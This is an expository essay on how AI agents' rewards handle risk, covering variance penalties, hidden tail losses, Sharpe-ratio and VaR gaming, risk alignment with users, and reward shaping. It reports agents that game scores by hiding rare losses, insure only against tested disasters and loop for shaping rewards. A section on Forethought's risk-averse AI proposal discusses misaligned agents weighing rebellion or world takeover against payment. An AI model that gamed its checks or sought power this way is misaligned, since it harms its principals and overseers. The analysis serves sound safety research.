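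An agent with this penalty can raise its score by throwing away part of a prize. If it commits to keeping only $1 of the $4 when it wins, the mean falls to 0.5 and the variance to 0.25, so the score is 0.25. Downside deviation avoids this problem because it counts only losses. The ticket has a downside deviation of zero, so it scores its full mean of 2.

### Penalties on a sequence of choices

The arithmetic so far concerns a single choice, but an agent that runs a shop makes many. Its designer then has to decide whether to penalise the variance of each step or the variance of the total. For two weeks with profits X₁ and X₂,

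Var(X₁ + X₂) = Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + 2 Cov(X₁, X₂),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two profits tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that each week's profit is equally likely to be $1 above or below its mean. The variances add up to 2. If the weeks are independent, the variance of the total is also 2. If the second week always repeats the first, the total has a variance of 4, and if the second week always offsets the first, it has none. A penalty on each week's variance treats all three cases alike, so the agent has no reason to hedge (to arrange gains that offset its losses).

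Some algorithms target another quantity, steady-state or long-run variance, which measures how much the reward varies from step to step once the process has settled down. *A unified algorithm framework* uses this measure. A shop that always earns nothing on Sunday and $2,000 on Monday has a positive steady-state variance, even though its owner knows exactly what she will receive.

For the variance of a discounted total, Sobel derived formulas in 1982 for policies that stay the same over time. The basic relation follows from the rule for splitting a variance into parts. Let v(s) be the variance of the return from situation s, r the next reward, s′ the next situation and J(s′) the expected return from there. Then

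v(s) = Var(r + γJ(s′)) + γ² E[v(s′)].

A penalty on each reward leaves out the J(s′) inside the first term. If the agent signs with a supplier who may turn out to be good or bad, today's profit can be certain even though profit for the rest of the year is uncertain.

Calculating this variance is much easier than finding the policy with the best trade-off. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Sobel's early study gave no algorithm for optimising it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the highest mean under a variance limit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows.

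Mannor and Tsitsiklis's proof builds an old arithmetic puzzle into the agent's task. Half the time, the task ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent is given a list of amounts and must choose whether to gain or lose each one. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, so the agent has to divide the list into two groups with equal sums. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also provide exact and approximate methods, but their running time depends on how large the amounts are. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the problem as lacking an efficient approach before proposing its own algorithm.

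### Plans that stop being best

Another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples shows a further difficulty, which even an agent that could do these calculations instantly would face. The agent can stop with nothing or accept a first reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it accepts, it then chooses a guaranteed second reward of either 0 or 1.

| Rule for the second choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score at λ = 3 |
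|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Take the 1 only if the first reward was 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For any λ above 2, the best plan at the start is to decline a free reward of 1 after a lucky first step. A penalty on the uncertainty of each reward at the moment of choice would not have this effect, because the second reward is certain either way. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn more generally that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards "may actively seek to incur losses in subsequent stages". In the shop, the agent could deliberately run bad promotions in December after an unusually good autumn.

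The plan is also what economists call time-inconsistent, meaning that it is best at the start but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Once the agent has received the first 1, no uncertainty remains. If it recalculates the objective at that point, taking the second 1 gives a total of 2 with no variance, and declining it gives a total of 1. The same formula can therefore produce different behaviour depending on how the agent plans. An agent that follows a fixed policy would still decline the second 1, while one that recalculates the objective at every step would take it.

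Giving away the extra 1 works as well as declining it, because only the money the agent keeps counts towards the variance. *Better than dynamic mean-variance* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2012) develops this idea for investors. An investor who trades over several periods and follows the standard plan is in effect aiming at a target for final wealth. If early returns push wealth past a certain threshold, more money makes it harder to land on the target. The investor can then withdraw cash, follow a revised plan with the rest, and still get the same mean and variance of final wealth as under the standard plan. The investor can spend the withdrawn cash or give it away.

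Cui and Li (2010), in *Better than Dynamic Mean-Variance Policy in Market with ALL Risky Assets*, show that this also happens when no safe asset exists. In a second version of their strategy, the withdrawn cash still counts towards the total, which then has the same mean as under the original plan but a lower variance. They trace the problem to the variance, which doesn't separate into one term for each period.

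The designer can avoid time inconsistency by using an increasing utility function of the total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis explain that the agent then needs to know its running total as well as its current situation. The designer can reward the change in the utility of that total at each step, and without discounting, these rewards add up to the change in utility over the whole run. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's proof about per-step rewards, because the running total is now part of the situation. With exponential utility, the agent doesn't need the running total to choose, because past gains multiply the utility of every option by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

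Another option is to keep the variance penalty but apply it to the logarithm of the return. Dai, Jin and colleagues show that this produces time-consistent investment policies. This method suits a portfolio better than a shop, because it works only if wealth stays above zero, and a shop can end up owing more than it owns.

### Losses that the record does not contain

A more dangerous fault concerns rare losses. Suppose a strategy earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 120 with probability 0.01 in each period. It loses an average of 0.21 per period (0.99 − 1.20 = −0.21). But the chance of 50 periods without a loss is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so in most 50-period records the strategy appears to earn exactly 1 every time.

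| Measure | Calculated from the true probabilities | Calculated from a 50-period record without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.21 | 1 |
| Variance | 144.9 | 0 |
| Sharpe ratio, with a safe rate of zero | −0.02 | No finite value (1 divided by 0) |
| Downside deviation | 12 | 0 |
| 95% VaR | No loss | No loss |
| 95% CVaR | Loss of 23.2 | No loss |

The CVaR figure is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, which are the 1% in which the strategy loses 120 and another 4% in which it gains 1. This gives (0.01 × 120 − 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 23.2. Someone who knows the probabilities can see the danger from variance, downside deviation or CVaR, but not from VaR, because the loss has a probability of 1%, which is below VaR's 5% threshold.

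An agent in the shop could follow a similar strategy without any financial products by cancelling the fire insurance, which would raise profit slightly every week until there was a fire. After a year without one, mean profit would be higher and the recorded variance unchanged, so a larger λ would make no difference.

Selecting the best of several strategies makes the problem worse. If a designer tests ten independent strategies of this kind for 50 periods each, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is over 99.9%. A designer who keeps the best scorer will choose a strategy with a perfect record over one that earns 0.5 on average with ordinary ups and downs. Training on a limited set of past data can have a similar effect.

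Collecting more data helps slowly. After 50 periods without a loss, a loss probability as high as 5.8% is still consistent with the record at the 95% confidence level, and the strategy would then lose about 6 per period on average. To rule out a negative mean at the same confidence level, the designer needs 361 periods in a row without a loss, which is almost seven years if each period is a week. The designer also has to know that the loss would be 120, and can't learn this from a record with no losses.

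Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate the danger with Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of its industry-leading Sharpe ratio in 1998. According to press reports, its manager told investors that the fund could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose money only if certain stocks fell by more than 30%. The fund had apparently sold put options, which pay the buyer when prices fall, so it was collecting premiums for insuring other investors against a crash. An art museum in Chicago lost nearly $43 million.

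### Raising the Sharpe ratio without skill

An investor can also raise the Sharpe ratio calculated from the true probabilities, rather than from a short record, because the ratio counts unusually high returns as risk.

Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will outperform the others. Using US shares from 1981 to 1999, they simulated the analyst betting on the better half of each industry and against the worse half. The strategy never had a losing year, and its average annual return in a typical industry was about 64%. Yet in half of the industries its Sharpe ratio barely exceeded 3, while ordinary strategies on paper often score between 1 and 3. The ratio was this low because the returns varied a lot from year to year, and it penalises variation even when every return is positive.

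An investor without foresight can exploit this by selling off the best outcomes. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate the effect for a share index whose expected return and volatility (the usual measure of how much its price moves) are both 15%, when the safe interest rate is 5%.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio over one year |
|---|---|
| Hold the index | 0.631 |
| Also sell call options, giving up most of the gains above roughly today's price | 0.731 |
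| Sell call options and put options at the best combination of prices | 0.743 |
| Highest possible ratio with any set of options | 0.748 |

The strategy with the highest ratio has limited gains and a long tail of losses. Scaled to the same mean return as the index, it beats the index only when the index ends the year between a loss of about 4% and a gain of 25%, which covers nearly 60% of outcomes. Its advantage on paper is equivalent to extra return, even though the investor has no extra skill.

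The Sharpe ratio also gives an investor reasons to change strategy partway through a period. If the average excess return so far is negative, the investor maximises the ratio for the whole period by borrowing heavily and taking a much larger position. After a good start, the investor does best by aiming for returns close to the past average, since unusually high returns would add variance. An agent scored on its Sharpe ratio over a year would therefore have a reason to gamble after a bad first half.

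Srivastava and colleagues warn that a trading agent trained only on the Sharpe ratio may hack its reward. They give this as a reason for their composite reward but do not demonstrate it experimentally. The options results show mathematically that the opportunity exists, but not how often a learning algorithm will find it.

### Limits on value at risk

A designer who worries mainly about large losses might cap VaR instead of penalising variance. But VaR doesn't depend on how bad the worst cases are. Suppose the steady gain in the hidden-loss strategy rises from 1 to 1.3, which makes the mean slightly positive at 0.087. An agent that maximises its mean under a cap on 95% VaR would take this bet at any size it could finance, because the VaR would never show a loss.

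The VaR of a whole portfolio can also exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts, which is why Artzner and colleagues (1999), whom Basak and Shapiro cite, objected to VaR. Five independent copies of the original strategy have a 4.9% chance of at least one loss, so their combined 95% VaR still shows no loss. A sixth copy raises the chance to 5.9%, and the VaR jumps to a loss of 115. A firm that gave each of six agents its own VaR limit would not know its total exposure.

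Basak and Shapiro studied how an investor should behave under such a cap. Their investor maximises expected utility but must keep the probability of ending below a wealth floor within a limit such as 1%. In moderately bad market conditions, the best strategy provides just enough protection to stay at the floor. The investor leaves the worst conditions, up to the permitted probability, uninsured, because insurance against them is the most expensive and the cap treats ruin the same as a small shortfall.

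The cap also protects the investor against moderate losses at the expense of larger losses in the worst conditions. In the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated, those larger losses were 1% to 10% greater than an uncapped investor's. The cap can also increase risk-taking. When the market has fallen and it is unclear whether the investor will finish above the floor, the best strategy can be to hold more shares than an uncapped investor would, in the hope of recovering.

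These results depend on the assumed market. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allow for sudden price jumps and find that the investor moves closer to full protection, which reduces the problem. The effect on other investors is also disputed. Basak and Shapiro find that VaR limits make a falling market more volatile, but Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that the limits tend to reduce volatility overall, with undesirable effects in some cases.

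### Tail measures, manipulation-proof scores and stress tests

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses below the floor, valued at market prices, instead of the probability of those losses. An investor under this limit buys at least some protection for the worst conditions and never holds more shares than an investor with no limit. In many realistic cases, losses in the worst conditions are two to ten times as large under a VaR cap as under this limit, though the ratio depends heavily on how strict each limit is.

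CVaR has a similar advantage over VaR because it includes the size of the losses beyond the cutoff. But the worst 5% of a 50-period record is only two or three periods, and the designer may not have seen a serious loss. CVaR can also be nearly the same for a rare loss and a much rarer, much larger one. If the hidden loss changes from 120 with probability 0.01 to 12,000 with probability 0.0001, the 95% CVaR only falls from 23.2 to 23.0. The chance that a 50-period record doesn't contain the loss rises from 60.5% to 99.5%, and the new loss might bankrupt the owner.

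Goetzmann and his three co-authors later looked for a score that unskilled investors could not manipulate. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), they find that gaming can substantially raise popular measures even when trading is expensive, and they describe a measure that resists it. This measure resembles the average of a power utility function over the investor's past returns. For a return r in each period and a safe rate of zero, it is

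M = (1/(1 − ρ)) × ln(average of (1 + r)^(1−ρ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a higher ρ means greater caution. Higher returns always raise M, so there is nothing to gain from throwing money away. Rácz explains what "manipulation-proof" means here: knowing the formula is not enough to improve the score, and a fund manager needs real information or skill.

With 200 at stake at the start of each period, the hidden-loss strategy returns 0.5% in a good period and loses 60% in a bad one. With ρ = 3 and the true probabilities, the measure M is about −2.1% per period, far below the average return of −0.1%. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* likewise finds that the measure penalises tail risk that variance misses. But in a record without a loss, M is +0.5%. The protection against manipulation applies to the score an investor can expect on average, so a lucky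 record can still mislead.

Measuring performance is also easier than designing pay that rewards it. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior results and capture a sizable part of the fees intended for skilled managers. Delaying payment, reclaiming bonuses and penalizing bad results do not solve this. A training reward is closer to a measure than to a fee, since an AI agent doesn't keep the money. But a customer who pays the company selling the agent according to the agent's profits faces the same problem as an investor who hires a fund manager.

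Stress tests can reveal a risk before it causes a loss. The designer simulates a disaster, such as a 40% fall in the market or a fire in the shop, and calculates how much the agent's current position would lose. A test with a fall of more than 30% could have exposed the danger in Integral's fund, and a simulated fire would reveal that the insurance had been cancelled. The designer can run these tests without knowing how likely the disaster is, as long as it is possible.

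These tests cover only disasters that someone has thought of. If the results also count towards the agent's score, the agent gains by protecting itself against the tested disasters and taking risks elsewhere, much as Basak and Shapiro's investor takes risks with the losses that a VaR cap leaves out. For example, an agent that knows its designer tests for fire but not flood can keep its fire insurance and cancel its flood insurance. Designers can make this harder by keeping some tests out of training and changing the tests regularly, but the tests will still miss any disaster that nobody has imagined.

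## Whose attitude to risk an AI agent should have

A designer who sets λ, the weight on the risk penalty, decides how willing the agent is to gamble. Two people can agree on every value and probability and still want different settings. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners who both value a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one and think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. One takes the chance, and the other books the mediocre restaurant. An AI assistant given only their rankings and the probabilities could not choose correctly for both.

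### Users, developers and the public

In the shop, the owner bears most of the trading losses. The agent's developer risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and staff, suppliers and neighbours suffer if the shop fails. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three positions, taken from Thoma (2023), on whose attitude to risk should count.

| Position | Attitude the agent should have | Who settles it for the shop |
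|---|---|---|
| Deferential | That of the person it acts for | The owner |
| Required | One correct attitude, whatever the user or developer prefers | A law, a professional standard or a theory of rational choice |
| Permissive | Any reasonable attitude | The developer, within limits |

Buchak (2017) argues that someone who decides for several people, or for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown, should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

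Whose attitude to risk an agent should have depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If she is cautious only as a way of getting money, she has lost nothing she values, but if she also objects to the gamble itself, she has lost something despite the win. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that an agent that represents its user, for example by writing emails for her, should copy the user's attitude to risk. For an agent that is more like a tool, the developer can set the attitude and let users choose from a menu.

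An agent that defers to its client's attitude to risk may still not know how much risk to take. According to figures from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 in a conservative portfolio would have grown to about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. A client who fears both a bad year and a poor retirement therefore gives her adviser conflicting instructions about which portfolio to choose.

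### Learning a user's attitude

A developer who wants to copy a user's attitude might pick a formal theory of risk and estimate its parameters from her choices. But people's choices often don't fit the standard theory. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u(x) is the utility of x million dollars, the first preference requires

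0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second requires exactly the opposite. No utility function for money produces both.

Other theories can also explain this pattern, but in different ways. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers should not treat any one theory as the ground truth, and they note that detailed measurements of risk attitudes are inconsistent across people, methods and contexts. The broad finding that most people are risk-averse is more secure. Holt and Laury (2002) offered people ten pairs of lotteries in which the riskier option gradually became more attractive, and recorded when they switched to it. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and 6% to 15% were risk-seeking.

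The alternative is to learn from data without assuming a theory. An agent could imitate the user's past decisions, follow her description of herself, or use a model trained on her preferences between options. Hypothetical lotteries are a convenient source of such preferences, but Clatterbuck and colleagues report that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. According to a summary of *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* on the Effective Altruism Forum, actual behaviour and people's general descriptions of their own attitudes are more reliable. Because there is so little good data on each user, assigning users to a few ready-made risk classes may work better than calibrating an agent to each person.

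Developers could offer such classes without training a separate model for each. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model with an adjustable risk level and tests it at levels not used in training.

### Limits on reckless settings

An AI agent that copied its user's attitude to risk would copy recklessness too. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a driver who likes to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit and cut across lanes, a preference that a self-driving car should not adopt. They list seven ways to set an agent's attitude to risk, from complete deference to one fixed attitude for everyone. In one of the milder ones, the agent learns from its user but the developer rules out unreasonable settings.

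The case for limits rests largely on responsibility. Today's agents can't be held morally responsible for what they do, and a user may not be able to foresee or control it. If the developer also denies responsibility, nobody is accountable for the harm. The argument is that the developer shares responsibility because it designs and supervises the agent. Google accepted some responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus in 2016, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund its chatbot had wrongly promised. Developers therefore have their own interest in preventing reckless behaviour.

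The main argument against limits is that they are paternalistic. That argument is strong when an informed investor risks only her own savings, but much weaker for the driver, whose passengers and fellow road users never agreed to the risk.

A developer that sets limits on an agent's risk-taking also has to check them at the stakes the agent will face. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value language models give up to avoid a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes of $10 and about 15% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at the lowest stakes and gave up about 8% at the highest, while two smaller open-weight models stayed close to neutral throughout. The cause is uncertain, though the models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data. An owner who tests an agent with a small account can't assume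 that it will treat a large one the same way.

### Agents for whom extra money matters less and less

Some researchers would deliberately give agents an attitude that few users share. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make this proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by a research organisation. They want protection in case training leaves an agent misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. The attitude applies to resources under the agent's own control, such as money and computing power. Its utility from w dollars is

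u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

which is the exponential utility behind the variance penalty, shifted so that it starts at zero. In their main example, α is 0.01. The agent then prefers $40 for certain (utility 0.33) to an even chance of $100 or nothing (0.32). Utility never exceeds 1, so an even chance of any fortune, however large, is worth no more to the agent than about $69 for certain. The models in the benchmark, which give up at most about 15% of a gamble's value, are nowhere near this cautious.

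Now suppose that a misaligned agent wants only to make paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If it valued every dollar equally, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to make cooperation worthwhile. A risk-averse agent needs far less. Let q be its estimate of the chance that a rebellion succeeds and p its estimate of the chance that humans pay as promised. If a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, it cooperates for a payment x when

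p(1 − e^(−αx)) > q, or x > (1/α) ln(p/(p − q)).

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.51, about $394 is enough, which Forethought converts to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. With p = 0.9, $81 is enough. No payment works if p is no higher than q, so the scheme can't restrain an agent that is almost certain it would win. Thornley and MacAskill hope to use it on earlier, weaker agents, which humans could pay to reveal their misalignment or to do safety research.

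α does not have to be set precisely. If it is 10,000 times smaller, the payment rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable for a very capable agent. But if α is too large, the agent prefers small, safe thefts. For example, given a choice between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of earning $394, it steals once α exceeds about 0.07.

Such an agent can still take sensible risks with its owner's money, because it is cautious only about its own. Hedge funds similarly use bonuses to make cautious traders bolder with the fund's money. For the shop, a suitable pay rule with α = 0.01 would give the agent $22 for a week with $4,000 of profit, $36 for $6,000 and $69 for $10,000. Pay rises faster than profit by just enough to cancel the agent's caution, so the agent would maximise expected profit and choose the aggressive policy, which the owner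 ranks last. She would have to make its pay depend on service too, and a mistake in the pay formula would misdirect the agent just as a mistake in the reward would.

### Training the attitude

Developers could write risk aversion into the documents describing how a model should behave, or train the model on hypothetical choices. Forethought also suggests using real payments. In one method, the agent chooses between options such as $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing, and training rewards it for choosing the option with the higher utility. With α = 0.01, the agent should take the gamble, because it should be almost risk-neutral about such small sums.

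Another method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, adds payments to ordinary training. The developer sets each payment so that the agent's utility rises in proportion to its reward, as in the shop's pay rule. A policy with higher expected reward then also has higher expected utility, and the developer doesn't need to know the probabilities the agent assigns. If a task has only two possible total rewards, the method has no effect on attitudes to risk, because every agent would try to make the better one more likely. The developer can solve this by letting the agent bet on its own success.

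This behaviour is appealing partly because it is easy to score. Calculating which of two lotteries has the higher utility is much easier than judging whether a million lines of code follow an instruction. Models also seem to learn the behaviour quickly. Forethought cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who used 32 training examples to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

### Objections to risk-averse agents

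The most serious doubt is whether an agent that learned caution from small gambles would stay cautious when it had a real opportunity to seize power. Developers can train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes up to $100,000, but they can't safely test a takeover. Thornley and others found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said they would be surprised if current techniques could make caution carry over in a superintelligent system. The reply is only that the chance of success, though uncertain, is high enough to justify trying, and the rest of the proposal depends on this claim.

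Another objection is that an agent this cautious would care so much about avoiding what its own goals count as catastrophes that it might disobey instructions that make one slightly more likely. Forethought answers that payment lets the agent secure part of its goal beforehand, which makes the catastrophe less bad for that goal. If the agent expects to do this in 50% of catastrophes, it will tolerate an instruction that doubles their probability, and at 90% it will tolerate a tenfold increase. But when the initial risk is tiny, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the agent would tolerate this only if it expected to secure part of its goal in 99.9% of catastrophes. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this attitude to risk with a goal such as maximising human welfare.

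Thornley applies the same reasoning to a harder case, in which honest advice has a 99% chance of leading to catastrophe, and rebellion has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe before the agent has secured anything. The agent still gives honest advice if doing so gives it at least a 49.5% chance of securing something before any catastrophe. He finds this plausible because an agent can make early progress on almost any goal. That may be true of making paperclips, but it is less obvious for goals that depend on the distant future.

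Readers of Forethought's newsletter also worried that paying weak agents to cooperate would prevent the failed rebellions that might alert the world to the danger. But an agent that reveals its misalignment for money provides a similar warning without the damage. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* adds that a rebellion would probably have to get quite far before it convinced anyone, and by then it might succeed.

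### When a budget creates an attitude to risk

An agent can also become reckless or timid without anyone choosing that attitude. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that simply maximises its total expected reward but has to stop when its budget runs out. If the budget is b and an outcome has reward R, the agent experiences the clipped reward

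max(−b, R).

An agent with $10 left can lose only $10, even if the outcome costs its principal $100. Economists call this limited liability. The value of an action to the agent is the expected reward, after capping losses at what the agent has left, plus the future rewards it can collect if it survives. The cap encourages the agent to gamble, but the risk of losing those future rewards encourages it to be cautious.

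| Budget | Time left | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Short | Gambles, ignoring how bad the worst outcomes are |
| Small | Long | Protects its survival, even at the cost of a lower expected reward |
| Large enough to absorb any likely run of losses | Any | Takes the action with the highest expected reward |

The shop's fire insurance shows both effects. Suppose it costs $100 a week, and each week there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that would cause $200,000 of damage and close an uninsured shop. The expected damage is $200 a week, so the insurance is worth buying. But if the agent's account holds only $5,000, its own expected loss in the final week is $5, so it cancels the policy. With 50 weeks left at $6,000 of profit a week, a fire would also cost the agent $300,000 in future profit. Its expected loss is then $305, so it keeps the policy. If the owner withdraws the profit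 each week, the agent cancels when roughly 16 weeks remain.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues use an AI assistant whose user ends the conversation when her satisfaction reaches zero.

| Action | Possible rewards | True mean | Clipped mean with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

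The assistant gives the extremely detailed answer when only one round is left, although the moderate one is better for the user. When many rounds are left and there is little satisfaction to lose, it tries to build trust slowly by asking for more detail.

In one experiment, five language models chose between two coins in a game with a starting budget of $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. Over ten rounds, silver is the better start. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, chose gold in the short game when they had time to think and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose silver. In the long game, all five models chose silver.

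Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and only some of the choices in the printed answers are good evidence that a model understood its limited liability. Gemini 2.5 Pro clipped its losses correctly in the short game but did not in the last round of the long one, where it reached the right choice by a faulty calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold after mentioning a "careful calculation" that it did not show.

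Increasing the penalty for the disastrous outcome has no effect, because changing it from −100 to −1,000 leaves the clipped reward at −10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer who can reward outcomes but not actions can still rule out the disaster if some other action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. In the assistant's last round, a bonus of more than 8 for the neutral outcome makes asking for more detail the best choice, but unfortunately this puts it ahead of the moderate answer as well as the extreme one. To favour the moderate answer over the extreme one without rewarding actions directly, the designer would have to give a positive reward for leaving the user dissatisfied.

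They also suggest a longer planning horizon, which makes survival more valuable. The extra time needed is roughly the value of continuing divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability, so it can be long when the two actions are almost equally safe. In one of their calculations, the agent stopped choosing the risky action only once the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. If the horizon is too long, an agent with a small budget can become overcautious.

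These difficulties arise because the model treats the agent's budget and its score as the same quantity. A designer who can separate them could end the run when the budget reaches zero but still subtract the full loss from the score. In the assistant's last round, the extreme answer would then score its true mean of 4.5, less than the moderate answer's 7.

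## Goals the designer adds to help or steer the agent

Designers add other goals to profit and risk for three main reasons.

| Kind of term | Why the designer adds it | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | People want it for itself | Unsold food goes to a food bank |
| Hint, or shaping reward | It helps the agent learn | Points for requesting prices from suppliers |
| Side-effect penalty | It guards against harm that nobody listed | A deduction for selling the refrigerator |

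Suppose an owner values a food donation at $150, and arranging it costs $100 in profit. The donation leaves the owner $50 better off, and a correctly weighted score rises by the same amount. Now suppose the agent can earn 150 points, each counting as a dollar in its score, by spending a day requesting prices, but loses $100 in sales by doing so. The score again rises by 50, but the owner has lost $100. If the requests lead to cheaper supplies, the profit term already includes the saving.

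Let U be a policy's true value and H the total reward it gets from hints. The policy that maximises U + H can't have a higher U than the policy that maximises U alone, and may have a much lower one. Hints can still help in practice, because training seldom finds the best policy and an agent with hints may get closer to it in the time available. Knox and colleagues, who found hints in most of the driving rewards they reviewed, warn that faster learning can hide a drop in the best performance the agent can reach. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

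Side-effect penalties are harder to judge. The designer doesn't care about the refrigerator itself, but selling it might damage a goal the designer forgot to write down. Giving up profit to keep it is worthwhile only if such a goal exists.

### The cyclist that rode in circles

Designers use shaping rewards when the true reward arrives too late or too rarely to learn from. An agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it receives any useful feedback.

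In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

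Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on shaping, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and the goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A step right followed by a step left now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can then earn unlimited reward by going back and forth, so it never has a reason to finish.

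Subtracting 3 for every move to the left fixes this. The two steps then earn −2, as they did without the hint.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this remedy in a general form. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations that look closer to success. In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The hint for moving from s to s′ is

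F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tries this kind of hint on a humanoid robot, explains how it differs from ordinary shaping. An ordinary hint rewards the agent at every step for how good its situation is, whereas a potential-based hint rewards it for improvement.

The safety of this form follows from adding up the hints over a run through situations s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

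[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If γ = 1 and the agent rides in a loop, it ends in the same situation it started in, so the hints add up to zero.

With γ below 1, an agent that loops back to s after n steps collects (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s) from the hints, which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. But over an endless run γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so the hints add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's score changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

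This argument requires the potential to depend only on the situation. In an endless run with γ below 1, the potential must also stay within fixed bounds. If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state where rewards stop. If runs can end in different situations, γⁿΦ(sₙ) may differ between policies. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes this difference. For example, a designer might use the value of the shop's stock as the potential to teach the agent to keep its shelves full. If the potential stayed positive on the last day of the year, the agent would gain by hoarding stock, as it could under the original *Vending-Bench* score.

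Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of hint can make the agent's best policy a bad one in some task. To use such a hint safely, a designer has to know more about the task.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward. If that reward is misspecified, the shaped agent is still trained towards the same wrong policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential is V*(s), the total reward that the best policy would collect from s onwards, because the agent then finds out immediately when it makes a mistake. A designer who knew V* would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent crosses a grid, receiving a reward of -1 for each step, and its attempted moves succeed 80% of the time. They estimate V* as minus the distance to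 the goal, divided by 0.8.

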